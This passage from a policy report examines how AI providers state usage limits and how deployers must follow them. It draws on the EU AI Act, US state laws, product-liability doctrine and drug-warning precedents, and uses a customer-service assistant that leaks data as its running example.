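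| Spanish | Monitor | Weekly conversations by language, and replies stopped by the personal-data filter | At least 1% of a shop's weekly conversations, and at least 20 of them | The shop runs a Spanish test within seven days |
| Product descriptions | Text | None | None | None |

To block pasted emails, the software could reject messages with lines that begin "From:" or "Subject:" and ask customers to type the question in their own words. Suppose 1% of the online shop's 200,000 daily conversations include a pasted email, and the assistant leaks an address in 3% of those, as in the earlier example of 15 leaks in 500 conversations. Without a block, there would be 60 leaks a day. A block that catches 95% of the emails would still leave three a day, so the shop should keep the personal-data filter on as well.

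The Spanish trigger requires both a 1% share and a minimum of 20 conversations because language detectors make mistakes. If the detector labels 0.5% of English conversations as Spanish, a small shop with 700 conversations a week will have three or four false detections on average. By chance, the shop would reach the 1% threshold, or seven conversations, in about one week in 15. With 100 such shops, the provider would investigate six or seven false alarms a week and soon start ignoring them. The 20-conversation minimum prevents almost all of these false alarms.

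The provider also needs a rule for when to act on harm. If the filter stops a Spanish reply and a staff member confirms that it contained another customer's data, the provider should immediately check every shop's Spanish conversations for similar leaks. If any leaked data has reached a customer, the provider should switch Spanish off until it has fixed the problem. Reading a random sample of replies is a poor substitute for the filter because it can easily miss rare leaks. A weekly sample of 300 replies has a 95% chance of including a leak if one reply in 100 leaks data, but only a 26% chance if one in 1,000 does.

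The provider and the shop should agree on the triggers and responses before launch. Fentanyl manufacturers had to police doctors whose prescriptions made money for the manufacturers, and the HHS Office of Inspector General found that the FDA had limited power to make the manufacturers comply. A provider that charges per conversation faces a similar temptation to overlook a large customer's violations of a limit. The contract could make the pause automatic and let the shop appeal to someone outside the sales department. The provider could also publish how often each trigger went off and what it did in response, so that readers could see if the programme never removes anyone.

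### What the restrictions cost

Monitoring for privacy leaks can itself invade privacy. A filter has to read every reply to catch a leaked address, and a central archive of suspicious conversations would attract thieves. The filter should run on the shop's own system and send the provider only counts of flagged replies. Staff at the shop can check those replies and delete them after, say, 30 days. The Utah agreement similarly bars Nolla Health from selling patients' data and requires it to de-identify any individual records it shares with outside auditors for validation.

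Complying with restrictions also takes time, which burdens small deployers most. Fentanyl prescribing recovered after the first year of the programme, but the number of prescribers did not. Some doctors who rarely used the drug may have decided that enrolment wasn't worth the trouble, even if they had a suitable patient. Similarly, a shop with one engineer could give up on the order database because it can't run the test. A ready-made test would help, and the provider should not demand paperwork that nobody will read.

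The largest drawback of a restriction may be the lost benefit. If 5% of the online shop's conversations are in Spanish, having staff handle them at five minutes each would take more than 800 hours of work a day. The shop would probably leave most of those customers without an answer. So the provider should pay for a proper Spanish test as soon as several shops are interested, even if the first trigger has not gone off.

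A restriction can also become unnecessary. In 2017 the FDA ended the REMS for anaemia drugs after deciding that doctors were using them appropriately. The provider could set a review date for each block, perhaps three months away, and remove the block then unless recent tests show it is still necessary.

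## What the law asks of those who state limits and those who receive them

AI providers mostly decide which limits to publish, and deployers mostly decide whether to follow them. The EU's AI Act will take away some of that choice for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices, and AI for certain listed purposes, such as recruitment and policing.

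The customer-service assistant is not high-risk while it answers questions about parcels. Suppose one shop finds that it also summarises letters well and uses it to rank applicants for a warehouse job. Recruitment is on the list of high-risk uses, so the shop has turned the assistant into a high-risk system.

### Europe's duties on both sides

The European Commission's *Article 13* page gives the AI Act's rules on instructions for high-risk systems, as amended in July 2026. The provider must state the system's intended purpose, the accuracy it showed in testing, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. The instructions must also cover risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the definition of such misuse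 as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. The provider therefore has a legal duty to predict out-of-scope use.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act is weaker on missing data than American drug labeling rules. A drug label must state when there are no data on use in pregnancy, but Article 13 does not expressly require a provider to list what it never tested. A provider that never tested its system in Spanish could argue that it need not say so, although a regulator could reply that an untested language is a foreseeable circumstance affecting accuracy. The instructions must also be both "concise" and "complete", which is hard when there are 40 limits to state.

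According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers of high-risk systems must take measures to follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the systems, and monitor how they work. A deployer that has reason to think a system may be dangerous even when used as instructed must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities. Breaking these rules can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower).

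The effect of Article 26 will depend on how providers write their instructions. "Use with caution" is so vague that a deployer can hardly disobey it, and a regulator would struggle to prove a breach. A specific instruction such as "Do not let customers paste email threads into the chat" is much easier to enforce.

Article 26 also bars police who use facial recognition on recorded images from taking a decision that harms someone legally "based solely on" the software's output. This is close to the "sole basis" wording in the St. Louis policy, and it also lets police act on a match backed only by a misled witness. The reporting rules are better because they require police to document each use in the case file and send annual reports to regulators, which could eventually give Europe the count of searches that American researchers lack.

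### When a deployer becomes the provider

Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The shop that ranks job applicants would have to assess the system and write the documentation itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, the original provider must then help, which includes telling the new provider about "known limitations and failure modes" and giving it access for testing.

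The original provider does not have to give the shop any documents or help if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. This exception is understandable, since a provider that had to support every use it forbade would gain little by forbidding any. But it leaves a shop that ignores the prohibition with no right under Article 25 to learn how the assistant fails, even though the shop's applicants are the people most exposed to those failures. A provider that already has a list of failures could still send it to the shop with almost no effort.

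Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service may not be enough to keep an AI system from being classified as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) say that such an exclusion does not help if the provider's examples or marketing promote those uses. They also say that if a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes them. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as effectively a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and notes that many providers openly advertise their products for recruitment or legal research. The guidelines are a draft, and even a final version would not bind the courts.

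So the provider's advertising could determine who is responsible for the job rankings. If its website shows the assistant sorting job applications, the assistant was arguably high-risk from the start, and the provider keeps a provider's legal duties regardless of its terms. If every page, contract and sales presentation excludes recruitment, those duties pass to the shop. The provider's lawyers therefore have reason to read the sales material as well as the system card.

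The line will be harder to draw for other products. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank, warns that the intended purpose of general-purpose and agentic systems can be hard to identify. For example, an agent that sorts a manager's inbox might start ranking job applicants without anyone having decided that it should.

### Postponed dates, and separate rules for models

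The high-risk rules were due to apply to stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, in August 2026 and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, in August 2027. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an amending law in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason was that the technical standards were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline of the law which it has since updated, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026.

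Different duties have applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* notes that the company that makes a model and the company that builds a system on it may each have obligations. Article 53 of the Act requires the model's provider to give companies that build on the model enough documentation to understand its capabilities and limitations. The documentation must include the acceptable use policy and the tasks the model is meant for.

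The assistant's provider could demand this documentation from the company that supplies its model, but a shop that only uses the finished assistant could not, so it depends on the provider to pass on whatever matters. Open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. This exemption probably covers many of the models on Hugging Face that lack a limitations section.

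### What American states require

The United States has no federal counterpart to Articles 13 and 26. Two state laws and one settlement require companies to state limits, but none requires deployers to observe those limits.

| Rule | Who states the limits | What they must state | Who receives them |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | Intended uses and general restrictions on use | The public |
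| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Developers of systems that influence decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and similar matters | Intended uses, known harmful uses, known limitations, and when not to use the system | Deployers |
| Texas settlement, 2024 | Pieces Technologies | Known or reasonably knowable harmful uses and misuses, and limitations | Its customers |

SB 53 became law in September 2025. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists what a developer must publish with each new or substantially modified frontier model, including the model's intended uses, the languages it can produce, and any limits on use that apply to customers in general. This duty applies to every frontier developer, not only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Developers above that threshold must also summarise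 their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved.

A developer could meet those requirements by listing "general assistance" as the intended use and unlawful activity as the restriction, which would tell a deployer nothing about the model's weaknesses. It could also disclose how much an outside evaluator was involved without disclosing what the evaluator could not confirm, which was the important part of page 42 in the GPT-5.5 system card.

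Colorado's new AI law calls for more detail but is narrower than the one it replaced. The state repealed its 2024 AI Act in May 2026, before it took effect, and the new law is due to start on January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) cautioned that a lawsuit by the developer xAI could delay it. The new law drops the old one's duty of reasonable care and its annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

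The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) has two provisions that fit the evidence on drug warnings well. When a developer changes a system's limitations, it must notify each deployer directly, even if it also posts release notes. This resembles the letters to doctors, which were followed by larger changes than bulletin items were. And when a person appeals against a decision, the human reviewer must have access to the system's intended use and "material limitations", look at the underlying evidence, and not default to the system's output. If a similar rule had applied to the St. Louis police, someone would have had to look at the blurred picture of a masked man before relying on the match. However, the deployer has to offer this review only where it is "commercially reasonable".

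Colorado also exempts a chatbot from the law if an acceptable use policy forbids using its output for decisions of this kind and nobody markets, configures or intends it for them. As in the European draft, a written prohibition is not enough by itself.

The Texas case was about a performance claim. Pieces Technologies sold software that summarises patients' records, and at least four large Texas hospitals used it. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, which the state's attorney general alleged was probably inaccurate and misleading. In September 2024 Pieces agreed to explain how it calculates such figures and to tell customers about harmful uses, misuses and limitations that it knows of or reasonably could know of. It denied wrongdoing and paid no fine.

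By the rule of three, a company would need about 300,000 independent summaries without a severe error to support a rate as low as 1 in 100,000. A hospital could have asked how many summaries Pieces had checked and who decided which errors were severe. The settlement binds only one company, but its phrase "reasonably could know of" is useful because it covers limits a company would have found if it had looked.

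### Failure to warn, and the doctor in the middle

Courts can also hold a company liable for failing to state a limit. In American law, a product is defective if reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving them out made the product unsafe. An injured person must usually show that a better warning would have prevented the injury. Courts in many states make this easier by presuming that people would have followed an adequate warning, unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. This presumption is optimistic about how people behave. After the drug cisapride received a boxed warning, the share of users with a contraindication fell by only about two percentage points.

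American courts have traditionally applied product liability law to physical goods, so whether it covers AI software is unsettled. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a Character.AI chatbot go ahead, but other courts may disagree.

Under the learned intermediary doctrine, the manufacturer of a prescription drug generally has to warn the doctor and not the patient, because the doctor knows the patient, can weigh the risk against the benefit, and controls access to the drug. A patient who sues must normally show that a better warning would have changed what the doctor did, and often loses if the doctor testifies that it would not have. The Restatement (Third) of Torts makes an exception where the manufacturer has reason to know that health professionals will be unable to reduce the risk. Some courts have applied that reasoning to mass vaccinations, where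 nobody assesses patients individually.

An AI provider would like deployers to fill the doctor's role, so that it could warn only the shop and leave the shop responsible for its customers. The Restatement's exception suggests a sensible test, which is whether the deployer can reduce the risk. The shop can reduce the risk from pasted emails because an engineer can block them in an afternoon, while a customer has no way of knowing that the assistant leaks. The web-hosting company using GPT-5.5 can do less, because it can add a second monitor but can't inspect the safeguards that the AI Security Institute was unable to verify.

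Medical AI is a harder case still. *Regulating the Off-Label Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* argues that developers who train algorithms on protected health data cannot share the details of how the algorithms work. The doctor then has a licence and knows the patient, but lacks the information needed to judge the tool. A deployer with no medical training would lack that information too, along with the licence and the knowledge of the patient.

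Outside medicine, American courts have a related rule for suppliers who sell through a knowledgeable business. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), an asbestos case, California's Supreme Court held that a supplier can rely on a buyer to protect people further down the chain, but only if it actually and reasonably relies on the buyer. That standard would be demanding for AI. If the provider's records show that 90 of 100 shops accept pasted emails despite the warning, it can't reasonably claim to rely on the shops.

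Deployers can therefore play the doctor's part for only some limits. The provider has the best case for leaving a risk to deployers when the limit names an action, deployers can take it, and the provider has no sign that they are failing to. When those conditions don't hold, the provider should fix the fault or block the use.

### When a disclaimer does not protect

Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was travelling after a grandmother's death, that customers could buy a full-price ticket and claim the lower bereavement fare within 90 days. The airline did not give the discount after travel, and stated this on another page of its website. It refused the refund and argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 the tribunal ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest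 and fees. It saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of an airline's website against another.

Blanchard and colleagues cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada* as a sign that disclosure gives an organisation only limited protection. That is probably right, but the case is weak evidence for it. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. The correct information was also on a separate page, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether displaying "AI can make mistakes" beside the chatbot's answer would have changed the outcome. Blanchard and colleagues also point to lawyers whom courts have punished for filing invented citations. Those lawyers could hardly have claimed that nobody warned them about AI errors, and the courts treated the mistakes as the lawyers' own failure to check.

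The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that go on sale after December 9, 2026, and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. According to its preamble, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer cannot escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect. Companies also can't use a contract to limit what they owe an injured person.

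The Directive would not help a customer whose address the assistant leaked, because it does not count an invasion of privacy by itself as damage. That customer would have to rely on data protection law. Someone injured by the assistant's bad advice on combining medicines could have a claim under the Directive, and a notice that "responses may be inaccurate" would be a poor defence.

American law takes a similar position, though less bluntly. Under the Restatement, a company that can reasonably design a risk out of its product should do so, not merely warn about it. If the assistant's provider could block pasted emails with a few lines of code, even a very clear contraindication might not protect it from liability.

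Marketing can also override a disclaimer. Arnall Golden Gregory's *AI Claims — Yay or Oy?* describes a warning letter that the FDA sent in August 2025 to a company whose marketing suggested that its software could predict falls or cognitive decline. The software had clearance for a narrower purpose, and the FDA thought the claims implied a diagnostic use outside that clearance, even without the word "diagnosis". According to the law firm, promotion shapes intended use as well as labelling does, so a product can fall outside its clearance with no change to its code. A warning letter gives the FDA's opinion and not a court's, but few companies will want to challenge it in court.

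### What liability encourages

These rules push companies to warn, but not all of them push companies to warn well. Suppose the provider's lawyer wants to add a 41st caution to the list that goes to shops. It covers a minor fault that has a one in 10,000 chance of leading to a $1 million lawsuit, which the caution would defeat. The caution is therefore worth $100 to the provider, and it costs nothing to print. But if the longer list causes one more shop in 100 to overlook the warning about pasted emails, and that shop is as busy as the online shop in the earlier example, about 60 more customers a day will have their addresses leaked. The provider still comes out $100 ahead, because the leaks harm the customers instead.

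The presumption that people follow adequate warnings increases the temptation to add more of them, because an injured person can win a case over a missing warning that nobody would have read. The European Directive reduces this temptation by making a long list less useful in court, but a company may still hope that one more sentence will help.

Deployers have the opposite temptation, to know as little as possible. A shop that tests the assistant with its order database and sees it open the wrong customer's record has created evidence that a lawyer can later use against the shop. If it never runs the test, it can say it didn't know about the problem. Providers have a similar temptation. Under Colorado's law, the maker of a component does not count as a developer if someone builds the component into a covered system without the maker's "actual knowledge". A provider that asks each shop to record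 what it uses the assistant for could acquire duties that a competitor avoids by not asking.

The best way to stop deployers from avoiding knowledge of a system's problems is to require them to look. When deployers must monitor a system and report what they find, as Article 26 requires, ignorance is a violation rather than a defence. The Product Liability Directive adds to the pressure by requiring courts to presume that a product was defective if the company refuses to disclose relevant evidence, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. Standards based on what a company should have known, like the one in the Pieces settlement, also remove much of the incentive not to look.

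Under the US Federal Rules of Evidence, an injured person generally can't use a warning that a company added after an accident to prove that the company should have given it earlier. This lets a provider announce a new limit without admitting that it should have disclosed the limit before. The protection often doesn't cover the test that revealed the problem, so a company may still hesitate to run it.

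Compulsory testing and reporting work only if somebody reads the results and acts on them. The makers of fast-acting fentanyl reported signs of widespread unsafe prescribing to the FDA more than five years before stricter rules took effect. Colorado's new law drops the annual impact assessments that its old law would have required. From December 2027, European duties to monitor and report will cover the shop that uses the assistant to rank job applicants, but not the 99 others that use it only to answer customers. For those shops, the provider would have to write the duties into its contracts.
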